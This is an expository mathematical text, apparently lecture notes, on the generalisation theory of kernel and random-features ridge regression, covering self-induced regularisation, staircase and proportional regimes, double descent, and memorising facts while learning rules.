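In the formula for ridge regression, c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, the number κ simply adds to λ. The full kernel with penalty λ therefore fits the low-degree part like a polynomial kernel with penalty λ + κ. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* names this effect self-induced regularisation. The fit recovers the degree-k part of the target, for k ≤ ℓ, up to a factor of about

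nξₖ/(nξₖ + λ + κ).

For a fixed h with positive coefficients up to degree ℓ, both κ and λ* approach constants as d grows, while nξₖ is at least of order n/d^ℓ and goes to infinity. Any λ below λ* then has a negligible effect. For the ReLU kernel at d = 100 and n = 1,000, ℓ is 1, nξ₁ is 2.5, κ is about 0.091 and λ* is 0.25. The factor for the linear part is roughly 96% at λ = 0 and 88% at λ = 0.25, and both approach 100% as n/d grows.

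### Fitting the noise without harm

At λ = 0 the fitted function passes through every label, noise included. Theorem 5 describes the approach to this point: for λ < λ*, the training error is at most about

(‖f*‖₂² + τ²) · (λ/(λ + κ))².

With κ = 0.091 and λ = 0.001, this is 0.012% of the labels' mean square. Yet by Theorem 4, the test error is still close to the floor. Classical advice would be to choose a larger λ to avoid fitting the noise.

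The fit follows the noise, but only at the training points. The high-degree part of the kernel centred on xᵢ is a narrow spike, with height κ at xᵢ and a typical size of only d^(−(ℓ+1)/2) elsewhere. The prediction contains n such spikes, which are tall enough to absorb whatever the low-degree fit misses at the training points. At a new input, their combined mean square is of order n/d^(ℓ+1). Noise also affects the low-degree fit, as in any regression with about d^ℓ coefficients, and adds an error of order d^ℓ/n.

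Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, proved a bound with exactly these two terms. For inputs with independent coordinates, the noise raises the test error of the interpolating solution by at most a constant times

d^ℓ/n + n/d^(ℓ+1).

The sum is smallest at n = d^(ℓ+1/2), midway between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) on a logarithmic scale, and is no longer small when n is close to a whole power of d. More data can therefore make the prediction temporarily worse each time n nears the next power. The authors checked this by fixing n at 5,000 and varying d, and the variance peaked at the predicted dimensions. Theorem 4 does not cover these borderline cases, but exact formulas exist for n proportional to d.

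### Two targets

The function x₁³ − 3x₁ is the Hermite polynomial He₃ of one coordinate. On the sphere it is almost purely cubic, with a linear part that makes up less than 0.1% of its mean square at d = 100. Ghorbani and colleagues use it to illustrate the floor for multi-layer networks in the kernel regime, which do no better on it than a constant unless n is at least d^(3−δ). With 10,000 samples at d = 100, the counting bound limits any rotation-invariant kernel to learning 5.8% of the cubic part on average. Someone who knew that only x₁ matters could fit a cubic polynomial in x₁ to four noiseless samples. A rotation-invariant kernel cannot favour x₁ over any other direction, so it needs enough data to determine all 171,600 cubic coefficients.

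The table gives the unlearned shares for both targets in the limit of large d, when n is well inside each range and the kernel's coefficients aₖ are all positive. The shares for the ReLU neuron were computed earlier from its Hermite coefficients.

| Samples n | Range at d = 100 | Highest degree learned | ReLU neuron: unlearned share of variance | x₁³ − 3x₁: unlearned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
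| d to d² | 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 26.7% | 100% |
| d² to d³ | 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 3.3% | 100% |
| d³ to d⁴ | 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3.3% | 0% |

The condition on the aₖ matters in the last row because the two-layer kernels built from plain ReLUs have a₃ = 0, so they never learn the cubic target, however large n is.

The error for the neuron does not fall at d³ samples, because the neuron has no cubic part. Ghorbani and colleagues take dimensions of 100 or more and sample sizes between 10⁴ and 10⁸ as typical of modern machine learning. At d = 100, this range runs from d² to d⁴, where the limiting error stays at 3.3%. The actual error would start to fall somewhat before 10⁸ samples, because there are 4.4 million coefficients of degree 4, fewer than d⁴ = 100 million.

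### The objection from classical theory

Statisticians have long proved theorems that seem to say the opposite, namely that kernel regression converges to the target, and does so as fast as any method can. In the oldest form, a target with β derivatives has an expected test error of at most

C(d) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

More recent versions measure smoothness relative to the kernel, and work on them continues. Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, considers ridge regression on M random features and proves that, with high probability and for large enough n and M, the test error is at most a constant times

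n^(−s/(s+γ)).

Here s describes how smooth the target is, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues decay. No method can improve on this exponent for the whole class of targets. Wang's result extends earlier ones to rougher targets and to noise with heavy tails. The optimal λ depends on s and γ, which a user doesn't know. *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2026) gives a rule that picks λ by comparing neighbouring candidates on the data and still attains the rate up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound contains a floor or a staircase.

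Both sets of theorems are correct. They differ in what stays fixed as n grows, and the difference enters in the assumption about the target. Wang's smoothness assumption, known as a source condition, bounds the quantity

‖f*‖ₛ² = Σₖ ξₖ^(−s) ‖Pₖ f*‖₂²

by a constant R². For s = 1 it is the squared norm that appears in the ridge penalty. Dividing by small eigenvalues makes high-degree functions very expensive. If the kernel's scale is such that K(x, x) = 1, then ξₖ is at most 1/B(d, k), and at d = 100 the squared norm of x₁ is at least 100, while that of x₁³ − 3x₁ is at least 940,000.

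For a target with a finite norm, the classical estimate gives the same sample size as Theorem 3. Let λ′ = (λ + κ)/n be the effective penalty per sample. Ridge regression leaves a fraction (λ′/(ξₖ + λ′))² of the degree-k part unlearned, which is at most λ′/(4ξₖ). Summing over all degrees bounds the unlearned error by λ′‖f*‖₁²/4. For x₁³ − 3x₁, the squared norm is of order d³ and λ′ can't fall below κ/n, so this bound is of order d³/n and guarantees nothing until n reaches about d³.

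The conflict appears only if R stays constant while d grows. The source condition then requires the mean square of the degree-k part to be at most of order d^(−ks). Such a target has almost no high-degree part, so the error can go to zero even though the kernel learns no more degrees than before. The convergence theorem of Liang and colleagues relies on a condition of this kind, which corresponds to s = 2.

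*Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers both situations in one theorem, for n growing as a power of d. Setting s = 0 bounds only the target's mean square. In that case, if the target keeps a fixed amount of weight just above the learnable degrees, the error stays of constant order at every λ. If s > 0, the error vanishes with a suitable λ. For example, when n = d^1.5 and s = 1, the best achievable error is of order 1/d, and ridge regression attains it with a penalty so strong that it learns little besides the target's mean. The target's linear part is no larger than 1/d, and estimating it would add more error through noise than it would remove.

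This case also qualifies the claim that interpolation does no harm. At λ = 0 the error is of order d^(−1/2), which still vanishes but is much larger than 1/d. For n = d^1.5, Lu and colleagues' threshold is s = 0.5. Interpolation keeps the optimal rate up to that smoothness and has a worse rate beyond it. The difference doesn't appear in Theorem 4 because any vanishing error is treated as zero there.

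The assumption on the eigenvalues also hides the effect of dimension. For the ReLU NTK on a sphere of fixed dimension, Lu and colleagues quote the known result that the j-th largest eigenvalue lies between C₁(d)·j^(−d/(d−1)) and C₂(d)·j^(−d/(d−1)). At d = 100, this describes a smooth decay with exponent 1.01. The actual eigenvalues come in long flat blocks with steep drops between them, so the unspecified constants must be far enough apart for the bounds to hold across every drop. Wang's constants do not depend on n or M, but the theorem allows them to grow with d.

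At d = 100, the ReLU neuron has infinite norm in the space of the ReLU RF kernel, because each degree k with nonzero ξₖ contributes ‖Pₖ f*‖₂²/ξₖ = B(d, k) to the squared norm, and B(d, k) grows without limit as k increases. Theorems that assume a finite norm therefore don't apply to it. Wang's theorem applies, with s just below 3/(d + 2), or about 0.03. The older bound gives nearly the same exponent, because the kink in the ReLU limits β to just under 3/2, which gives a rate of about n^(−3/103), or n^(−0.03). The error converges to zero, but at this rate halving it takes about 20 billion times as many samples.

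## Exact test error when samples grow in proportion to dimension

The staircase theorems leave a gap around each whole power of d. At d = 100, for example, a sample of 200 or even 1,000 is too close to d for them to be accurate. The proportional regime fills this gap. Here n and d grow together at a fixed ratio n/d, and in a model of finite width N grows with them at a fixed ratio N/d. The test error then converges to a value that explicit formulas give. (Other formulas cover sample sizes near d² and higher powers.)

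The formulas describe the target by two numbers, the mean square F₁² of its linear part and the mean square F⋆² of everything above degree 1. The label noise has variance τ², as before. We assume the target has mean zero to keep the formulas short.

### A random feature as a linear function plus noise

Take a neuron with a unit weight vector w. For large d, ⟨w, x⟩ is close to a standard Gaussian variable G, and the neuron's output splits into

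σ(⟨w, x⟩) = μ₀ + μ₁⟨w, x⟩ + μ⋆z, where μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The first two terms are the constant and linear parts, and μ⋆z contains everything above degree 1. The variable z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with every linear function of x. For the ReLU, μ₁² is 0.25 and μ⋆² is about 0.091.

Each z is a function of x rather than true noise, but the z's of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. The correlation between two of them is at most the squared cosine between their weight vectors, typically about 0.01 at d = 100. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari proved that, for a linear target with label noise, replacing every z with an independent Gaussian variable does not change the limiting test error of ridge regression. This property is called Gaussian equivalence.

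The artificial features contain information about x only through the projections ⟨w, x⟩, so a weighted sum of them is a linear function of x plus noise. The regression cannot fit the target's nonlinear part, which is uncorrelated with all linear functions. Each label therefore amounts to a linear signal plus noise of variance F⋆² + τ². The nonlinear part and the label noise both raise the test error by corrupting the training labels, but the nonlinear part raises it further because it is missing from the prediction.

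Mei and Montanari's theorem for nonlinear targets assumes that the nonlinear part of the target is a random function with no preferred direction, drawn once and used for all samples. Their simulations suggest that the result also holds for nonrandom nonlinear functions.

The earlier approximation K ≈ K≤ℓ + κI applies the same idea to kernel matrices. Here ℓ is 1, and κ is a₂ + a₃ + …, the sum of the kernel's power-series coefficients above degree 1. With X for the n × d matrix of inputs and **1** for the vector of ones, it becomes

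K ≈ a₀**11**ᵀ + (a₁/d)XXᵀ + κI.

For the ReLU RF kernel matrix at d = 100, the diagonal entries are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are near 0.159. The linear term typically shifts an off-diagonal entry by about 0.025, and the quadratic term by only 0.0008.

Mei and Montanari trace this line of work to a 2010 paper by El Karoui, who showed that the eigenvalues of such matrices follow a scaled Marchenko–Pastur law, the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. When n = 2d, the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d range from about 0.17 to 5.8. The data therefore determine some linear directions much better than others, and an exact error formula must account for this spread.

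### The error at infinite width

Montanari presents a formula for ridge regression with any list of eigenvalues ξ₁, ξ₂, …, from a theorem that he and Chen Cheng proved in 2022. Ridge regression recovers the coefficient of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ξ up to an average factor of ξ/(ξ + λ_eff), where the effective penalty λ_eff solves

n − λ/λ_eff = Σⱼ ξⱼ/(ξⱼ + λ_eff).

The right-hand side is the effective number of coefficients that the model fits. When λ is 0, it equals the number of samples. If the kernel has infinitely many positive eigenvalues, λ_eff stays positive even when λ is 0, which is the general form of self-induced regularisation.

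In the proportional regime the sum has two main parts. There are d linear eigenvalues of size a₁/d. Each contributes the same amount,

s = (a₁/d)/(a₁/d + λ_eff),

which is the share of the linear coefficients that the fit recovers. The eigenvalues above degree 1 are far smaller than λ_eff, which is of order 1/d. Each contributes about ξⱼ/λ_eff, and together they contribute κ/λ_eff. The equation becomes

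n = ds + (λ + κ)/λ_eff.

By the definition of s, 1/λ_eff equals (d/a₁) · s/(1 − s). Substituting this and dividing by d gives

n/d = s + c·s/(1 − s), where c = (λ + κ)/a₁.

This is a quadratic equation for s with one root between 0 and 1. The kernel and the penalty matter only through c, the ratio of the total penalty to the kernel's linear weight.

The test error R has three sources. Shrinking the linear coefficients loses (1 − s)²F₁², and the nonlinear part adds F⋆². The third source is random error in the estimated coefficients. In an ordinary regression with d coefficients and many samples, this error is about d/n times the noise variance. Here the shrinkage multiplies it by s², and everything that the fit misses acts as further noise, so the relevant variance is τ² + R. Hence

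R = (1 − s)²F₁² + F⋆² + (d/n)s²(τ² + R),

and solving for R gives

R = [(1 − s)²F₁² + F⋆² + τ²s²d/n] / (1 − s²d/n).

For the RF kernel, Mei and Montanari's theorem leads to the same formula when N/d goes to infinity.

### The RF and NT kernels on a ReLU neuron

The running example is a single ReLU neuron with its mean subtracted and its variance scaled to 1, which gives F₁² = 0.733 and F⋆² = 0.267. The labels are noiseless, and λ goes to zero. Subtracting the mean makes the comparison fair, because the NT kernel of plain ReLUs has a₀ = 0 and would learn a constant only partially at these sample sizes.

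Both kernels have a₁ = 1/4. For the RF kernel, κ is 1/4 − 1/(2π), so c = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. With t = ⟨x, x′⟩/d, the NT kernel of the first layer can be written as

K_NT = t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π).

Its value at t = 1 is 1/2, which leaves κ = 1/4 and gives c = 1. The table lists the resulting errors. The last column shows ordinary least squares on the d coordinates of x, for which c = 0.

| n/d | Linear share s, RF | Linear share s, NT | Error, RF | Error, NT | Error, linear least squares |
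|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.595 | 0.640 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.434 | 0.474 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.326 | 0.338 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.296 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

All three methods approach the floor of 0.267 that the staircase theorem predicts for sample sizes between d and d². At n = 2d they are still far above it. The kernels, like linear least squares, learn only a linear function, but their high-degree weight acts as a ridge penalty, so they do better than least squares at this sample size.

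That penalty also explains the gap between the two kernels. The NT kernel has a weight of 0.25 above degree 1 and the RF kernel only 0.091, so the NT kernel shrinks the linear coefficients more. Adding an explicit penalty of λ = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 to the RF kernel would raise its c to 1 and make its limiting error match the NT kernel's exactly. Mei and Montanari note that a naive estimate of the self-induced penalty would be the variance of σ(G), since the diagonal of the kernel matrix exceeds the typical off-diagonal entry by that amount. This estimate, 0.341 for the ReLU, is too high because it includes the linear weight of 0.25, which helps the kernel fit the signal.

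The choice of target favours the RF kernel. If the direction w* is uniformly random, the average of f*(x)f*(x′) for a ReLU neuron is K_RF(x, x′), by the definition of that kernel. By a standard result on linear prediction, kernel regression with this kernel and with λ equal to the noise variance then has the smallest average squared error of any method whose predictions are linear in the labels, so no other kernel can have a smaller average error on a noiseless neuron.

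For other targets the best value of c is different. Ridge regression on a linear signal works best when

c = (F⋆² + τ²)/F₁²,

the ratio of disturbance to signal. For the noiseless neuron this is 0.363, exactly the RF kernel's value. A target with equal linear and nonlinear power would suit the NT kernel, with its c of 1.

Label noise also raises the best c, and enough of it reverses the ranking of the RF and NT kernels at λ → 0. At n = 2d, each unit of noise variance τ² adds 0.424 to the RF kernel's error but only 0.207 to the NT kernel's. The NT kernel therefore has the lower error once τ² exceeds about 0.18 (about 0.22 at n = 10d). With noise as strong as the target (τ² = 1), the errors at n = 2d are 0.858 for RF and 0.681 for NT.

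Tuning λ removes this difference. With the best penalties, about 0.34 for RF and 0.18 for NT, both kernels reach a test error of 0.655. The NT kernel remains worse after tuning only when τ² is below about 0.47, because the best c is then less than 1 and no positive λ can lower c.

### A finite number of neurons

With N neurons, the random features add a second source of randomness. The main theorem in *The generalization error of random features regression* covers it for every fixed λ > 0 and for all common activations. As N, n and d grow in proportion, the test error of the RF model approaches

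F₁²·B + (F⋆² + τ²)·V + F⋆².

B measures how much of the linear part the fit misses, and V measures how strongly the disturbance in the labels affects the prediction. Both depend only on N/d, n/d, the ratio μ₁²/μ⋆² and the penalty relative to μ⋆². The nonlinear part affects the error in the same two ways as before.

To compute B and V, Mei and Montanari build one large random matrix with a block for the neurons and a block for the samples, and express the error through derivatives of the logarithm of its determinant. They then calculate the effect of removing one neuron or one sample, which gives two coupled equations, one for each block. B and V are explicit functions of the solution.

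For λ → 0, the coupled equations reduce to the quadratic equation for s, with the smaller of N and n in place of n. The paper states B and V as ratios of long polynomials, but these simplify. Let c = μ⋆²/μ₁², and let R_∞ be the error at infinite width. If N is larger than n, the test error is

R = R_∞ + [(1 − s)F₁² + F⋆² + τ²] · n/(N − n).

If N is smaller than n, it is

R = [(1 − s)F₁² + F⋆²] · n/(n − N) + τ² · N/(n − N).

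In the second formula, the term in square brackets is the approximation error of N random neurons, which would remain even with unlimited data. The factor n/(n − N) accounts for the usual added error from estimating N coefficients from n samples. In the first formula, the last term is the error due to finite width, which shrinks roughly like n/N as neurons are added.

Both expressions go to infinity as N approaches n. For the noiseless ReLU neuron with n = 10d, the formulas give the following errors.

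| N/d | N at d = 100 | Test error for n = 10d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.66 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.33 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.295 |

Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this shape double descent. The error first follows the U-shaped curve of classical statistics, with its lowest point here near N = 2.5d. It peaks at N = n, where the model can first fit every label, and then falls again. It doesn't drop below the first minimum until the model has more than 22d neurons. For this particular target the formulas are symmetric in N and n, so the table also describes a model with 10d neurons and a growing number of samples. Montanari shows the same peak outside neural networks, in a regression whose features are noisy linear measurements of a hidden vector.

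### Why the peak does not need noise

In ordinary linear regression on the coordinates of x, the peak comes entirely from label noise. If the target is linear and the labels are noiseless, least squares recovers it exactly from d samples. In the RF model, however, the error becomes infinite at N = n even when F⋆² = τ² = 0, because the term (1 − s)F₁² · n/(N − n) remains.

Each random feature brings its own nonlinear component μ⋆z. A finite number of features cannot cancel these components completely, so they cannot reproduce even a linear function exactly. The misfit then acts like label noise. At N = n, typically only one coefficient vector fits all the labels, and it is usually very long. With more neurons, many vectors fit, and ridge regression with λ → 0 gives the shortest. Mei and Montanari also derived the limiting size of the coefficients. In their example, the squared length times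 N/d rises until N = n and then declines towards a constant, so by this measure adding parameters beyond N = n makes the model simpler.

They proved that, in the limit λ → 0, both B and V decrease steadily with N once N exceeds n. In all their plots for the RF model, error is lowest at the largest widths. But in simpler models with independent Gaussian inputs, error is lowest with fewer parameters than samples, unless the model omits some relevant variables by design.

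The double descent peak is a sign of too little regularisation. When λ is tuned to its best value separately for each N, the plotted error falls steadily as N grows, so wider models still do better but there is no double descent.

In these results, the infinite-width limit means that N is much larger than d but still proportional to it, which is why the floor F⋆² remains however large N/d becomes. Similarly, the theorem takes λ to zero only after d has gone to infinity. The authors expect the same error for exact interpolation at finite size, but they did not prove that the two limits can be exchanged.

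### When the smallest penalty is best

How clean do the labels have to be for λ → 0 to be the best choice? Mei and Montanari answer this in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio

ρ = F₁²/(F⋆² + τ²),

which counts the nonlinear part as noise. At infinite width there is a critical value of ρ. Above it the error is lowest as λ → 0, and below it some positive λ is better. They define the critical value through the root of a quadratic equation that contains n/d, but the dependence on n/d cancels and leaves

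ρ_crit = μ₁²/μ⋆².

(The formal proposition in *The generalization error of random features regression* prints the two inequalities the wrong way round, while the accompanying text has them right.)

The rule for the best c gives the same threshold. The RF kernel has c = μ⋆²/μ₁² when λ is zero, and a positive λ raises it. If the best c is 1/ρ and is below this value, the kernel already regularises too much, and any explicit penalty increases the test error.

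For the ReLU, the critical value of ρ is about 2.75. A linear target with noise variance one fifth of its own has ρ = 5, so λ → 0 is best. If the noise variance is five times the target's, ρ is 0.2 and a positive penalty helps. A noiseless ReLU neuron has ρ exactly at the critical value, so any label noise makes a positive penalty optimal. With the neuron's variance scaled to 1, the optimal penalty is λ ≈ 0.341τ².

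### Learning a rule while memorising exceptions

In all these results, fitting the noise is at best harmless. But it can be useful when a label that breaks the general pattern is a fact worth remembering, like the past tense of an irregular verb. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) studied this case in the proportional regime in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follows the rule sign(⟨w*, x⟩), and the rest are facts, each +1 or −1 at random. The training data look exactly like those of a rule with noisy labels, but the model is scored both on applying the rule to new inputs and on returning the correct label for each fact it was trained on.

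With squared loss, this problem fits into the same framework. The labels have mean square 1. Their linear part has mean square (2/π)(1 − ε)², and everything else acts as a disturbance. The best c is therefore

π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which agrees with the optimal penalty that Farné and colleagues derived. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.94.

Recalling every fact requires λ → 0. In this limit, any kernel with some weight above degree 1 fits all the training labels, whatever the values of ε and n/d. The kernel's linear weight μ₁² lets it learn the rule, and its higher-degree weight μ⋆² lets it store the facts. If μ⋆²/μ₁² equals the best c, a single fit recalls every fact and also generalises as well as any ridge regression with such a kernel can. A kernel with a smaller ratio can reach the same accuracy on new inputs only with a positive λ, and it then fails to recall some of the facts. A kernel with a larger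 ratio recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

At ε = 0.1 and n ≈ 2.2d, the lowest error rate on new inputs is 20.8%. The best possible method, which knows how the labels arise, reaches 20.1%. The formulas also give the error rates of fits that recall every fact:

| Kernel | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Error rate on new inputs with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| RF with the activation erf (a smooth S-shaped function) | 0.09 | 22.1% |
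| RF with ReLU | 0.36 | 21.2% |
| NT with ReLU, first layer | 1.00 | 20.8% |

The NT kernel, which did worse on the noiseless neuron, is almost ideal here because its stronger self-induced penalty suits the noisier labels.

The floor in squared error does not limit accuracy in this task. About 36% of the rule's mean square lies above degree 1, and no kernel can learn that part from a number of samples proportional to d. But a linear function with the right direction has the correct sign everywhere, so the error rate goes to zero as n/d grows. At ε = 0.1 it falls like 0.31·√(d/n), for every kernel and every fixed λ. The best possible method's error rate falls faster, in proportion to d/n. Numerical results for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, suggest the same slow rate as for squared loss. It is an open question whether a network with trained features could reach the faster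 rate and still recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars. The training set had 6,144 images in total. They froze the features of several convolutional networks and fitted only the output weights with ridge regression. With random two-layer features, the fit that was most accurate on new cats and dogs failed to recall a substantial fraction of the car labels. Training the two-layer features improved both accuracy and recall. With trained four-layer features, the most accurate fit recalled every car label. The experiment does not establish that depth alone caused this improvement.

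## When features and samples are both limited: the full map of regimes

With unlimited data the number of neurons decides which degrees the RF model learns, and with unlimited width the number of samples does. To see what happens when both are limited, let the number of neurons N grow like d^κ₁ and the number of samples n like d^κ₂. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved that the scarcer resource decides. If neither exponent is a whole number and the two differ, RF ridge regression learns the target up to degree

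ℓ = min(⌊κ₁⌋, ⌊κ₂⌋),

where ⌊κ⌋ is κ rounded down. Its test error approaches ‖P>ℓ f*‖₂², for each fixed target and for every λ between 0 and some threshold. In other words, the error is roughly the larger of two quantities: the error with the same n and infinitely many neurons, and the error with the same N and infinitely many samples.

### Conditions on the kernel

Mei and colleagues state their theorem for general inputs and features, including inputs on the sphere and inputs with random ±1 coordinates. Apart from technicalities, the theorem needs three conditions.

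The first is hypercontractivity, which means that a function g built from the kernel's leading eigenfunctions must not get most of its size from rare inputs. Formally, E[g²ᵏ] ≤ Cₖ · (E[g²])ᵏ for every whole number k. If x₁ is a standard Gaussian variable, the function x₁² − 1 has a fourth moment 15 times the square of its second moment, which is harmless. For a function that equals 1 on one input in a million and 0 elsewhere, the same ratio is one million. Ten thousand samples would usually include no input where this function equals 1, so no regression could learn it from them.

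The second condition, a form of symmetry, requires the kernel to have nearly the same value K(x, x) at almost all inputs after its leading eigenfunctions are removed. This value is the self-induced ridge penalty, so every sample receives nearly the same penalty. The condition holds exactly on the sphere.

The third condition is a gap in the eigenvalues. Let w_k be the kernel's total weight at degree k and w>ℓ its total weight above degree ℓ. If samples are scarcer than neurons, the condition reads

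w>ℓ/ξ_ℓ ≪ n ≪ w>ℓ/ξ_next,

where ξ_ℓ is the smallest eigenvalue among the learned degrees and ξ_next the largest among the others. If neurons are scarcer, N takes the place of n. For the ReLU RF kernel at d = 100, learning exactly the linear part requires 36 ≪ n ≪ 5,800, and learning exactly the linear and quadratic parts requires 720 ≪ n ≪ 7.5 million. A sample of 1,000 lies inside both ranges and far from the edge of neither, so the theorem is a poor guide at that size.

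### Equal numbers of neurons and samples

Hu and colleagues completed the map by computing the limiting error for the cases that the theorem leaves out. In one of these, N and n are proportional to each other and both lie between two steps of the staircase. Let r be the smaller of the two numbers divided by the larger. As λ → 0, their formulas reduce to

R = (‖P>ℓ f*‖₂² + τ²r)/(1 − r).

The error is infinite at N = n, as in the proportional regime, and swapping N and n does not change it. With noiseless labels, the error is within about 11% of its infinite-width value when there are ten times as many neurons as samples, and within about 1% when there are a hundred times as many. Letting N grow as a higher power of d than n does not lower the limiting error further.

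Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco had earlier proved that far fewer neurons, only about √n, are enough to match the kernel method. As Hu and colleagues explain, this is a classical type of result about convergence rates for targets in a fixed function space. With 10,000 samples it would suggest about 100 neurons, but at d = 100, so few random ReLUs cannot even represent every linear function exactly.

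### On a step

Suppose now that n is proportional to d^ℓ and N is much larger. The model learns every degree below ℓ completely and no degree above ℓ. At degree ℓ itself it recovers a share s of the coefficients. The formulas from the proportional regime carry over once n/B(d, ℓ) replaces n/d, where B(d, ℓ) ≈ d^ℓ/ℓ! is the number of coefficients at that degree:

n/B = s + c·s/(1 − s), where c = (λ + w>ℓ)/w_ℓ,

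R = [(1 − s)²F_ℓ² + F>ℓ² + τ²s²B/n] / (1 − s²B/n).

Here F_ℓ² is the mean square of the target's degree-ℓ part and F>ℓ² that of everything above it, which again acts as label noise.

For the ReLU kernel at ℓ = 2 and λ → 0, c is about 0.14. When n equals the number of quadratic coefficients, the fit recovers 69% of each one. The error on a noiseless ReLU neuron is then 10.6% of the variance, down from 26.7% before the fit learns any of the quadratic part. It falls to 3.3% once the fit has learned all of that part.

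If N is proportional to d^ℓ and n is much larger, the error is (1 − s)F_ℓ² + F>ℓ². The share s solves the same equation with N in place of n and with λ = 0. Label noise has no effect because there is enough data to average it out.

### When the error has several peaks

Noise can turn a step into a hump. In the formula for R, the factor that multiplies τ² is largest at n = (1 + c)·B, where it equals

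1/(2c + 2√(c(1 + c))).

For the ReLU kernel with λ → 0, this is 0.47 near n = 1.36d and 0.92 near n = 0.57d². With a linear target and noisy labels, the error is close to zero for n between d and d², rises to about 0.92τ² near d²/2, and then returns to zero. Near the peak, there is enough data for the kernel to start fitting quadratic functions but not enough to estimate correctly that their coefficients are zero.

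If the target does have a degree-ℓ part, learning it lowers the error and may hide the hump. Expanding the formula for small n/B gives a simple test: the error begins to rise as n approaches the step if

F>ℓ² + τ² > (1 + 2c)·F_ℓ².

A very small c can produce a hump even without this, since the error at n = B then becomes very large. For a ReLU neuron with variance 1, the inequality holds at the linear step when τ² > 1.0 and at the quadratic step when τ² > 0.27. With τ² = 0.5, the limiting error falls smoothly to 0.267, climbs to about 0.56 near n = d²/2, and then drops to 0.033. An RF model with d^2.5 neurons has the same hump and an infinite peak at n = N.

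Extra neurons can increase the error at such a hump. At n = d²/2 and τ² = 0.5, a model with d^1.5 neurons has a limiting error of 0.267, less than half that of the infinitely wide model, because it is too small to fit quadratic functions. As with the peak at N = n, choosing the best λ at each point removes the hump. Hu and colleagues also show that generalised cross-validation, a standard formula that estimates test error from the training data alone, is accurate throughout the map, so a user can find a good λ with it.

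Peaks can also come from the data. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, pooled training data from groups that differ only in scale, as when two hospitals record the same measurements in different units. They used linear random features and noiseless labels, which removes the usual causes of extra peaks. With n₁ samples at the large scale and n₂ at the small one, and with d larger than n₁ + n₂, the error has a first peak near N = n₁ and an infinite one at N = n₁ + n₂. If the second group's variance is ε times the first's, the first peak's height grows like 1/√ε.

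The large inputs dominate the squared loss, so a small model behaves almost as if it had only the n₁ large samples to fit. Each further group of much smaller scale adds another peak. Groups of 300, 200 and 500 samples, in order of decreasing scale, would put peaks near N = 300, 500 and 1,000. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob's experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. Data pooled from groups of different scales violate the symmetry condition of Mei and colleagues, because K(x, x) differs between groups.

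### Random coefficients and fixed targets

Hu and colleagues assume in their proof that the target's coefficients from degree ℓ upwards are independent random numbers with mean zero. Their formulas therefore hold for typical targets with given values of F_k², and they only conjecture that the formulas hold for every fixed target. The proof does not cover the ReLU neuron in the running example, because the 100 numbers in w* determine all 5,049 of its quadratic coefficients.

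Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, closed part of the gap. They take Gaussian inputs, with n and N both proportional to d², and cover many targets, including fixed ones that depend on a few directions. Their experiments compare a single-index target with a random polynomial whose parts have the same sizes. With squared loss in both training and testing, a purely Gaussian model predicts the error correctly for both targets. If either loss is different, such as hinge loss in training or the misclassification rate in testing, the prediction fails for the single-index target.

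The reason is the shape of the fitted function's distribution. For a single-index target, the fit contains a multiple of ⟨w*, x⟩² − 1, which is strongly skewed, whereas a random quadratic polynomial in many variables is nearly Gaussian. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, which agree in the two cases, but the rate of wrong labels depends on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues obtain correct predictions by adding the skewed term to the Gaussian model. As of 2026, the full map appears unproven for fixed targets on the sphere.

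### One formula for all sizes

A limit theorem requires a choice of exponents, and a single dataset doesn't come with any. Are 5,000 samples in 100 dimensions a multiple of d, a multiple of d², or d^1.85? Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, avoid the question with a formula that takes the actual n, N and kernel eigenvalues ξ₁, ξ₂, … as its inputs. It applies to each fixed target. In the limit λ → 0 it simplifies considerably. First find the number ν that solves

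Σⱼ ξⱼ/(ξⱼ + ν) = min(n, N).

Then compute

A = Σⱼ βⱼ² · ν/(ξⱼ + ν),

where βⱼ is the target's coefficient on the j-th eigenfunction. If N < n, A is the approximation error of N random features, and the test error is

R = (A + τ²N/n)/(1 − N/n).

If N > n, it is

R = R_∞ + (A + τ²) · n/(N − n),

where R_∞ is the error at infinite width. The formulas for the proportional regime, for the steps and for the stretches between them are all special cases.

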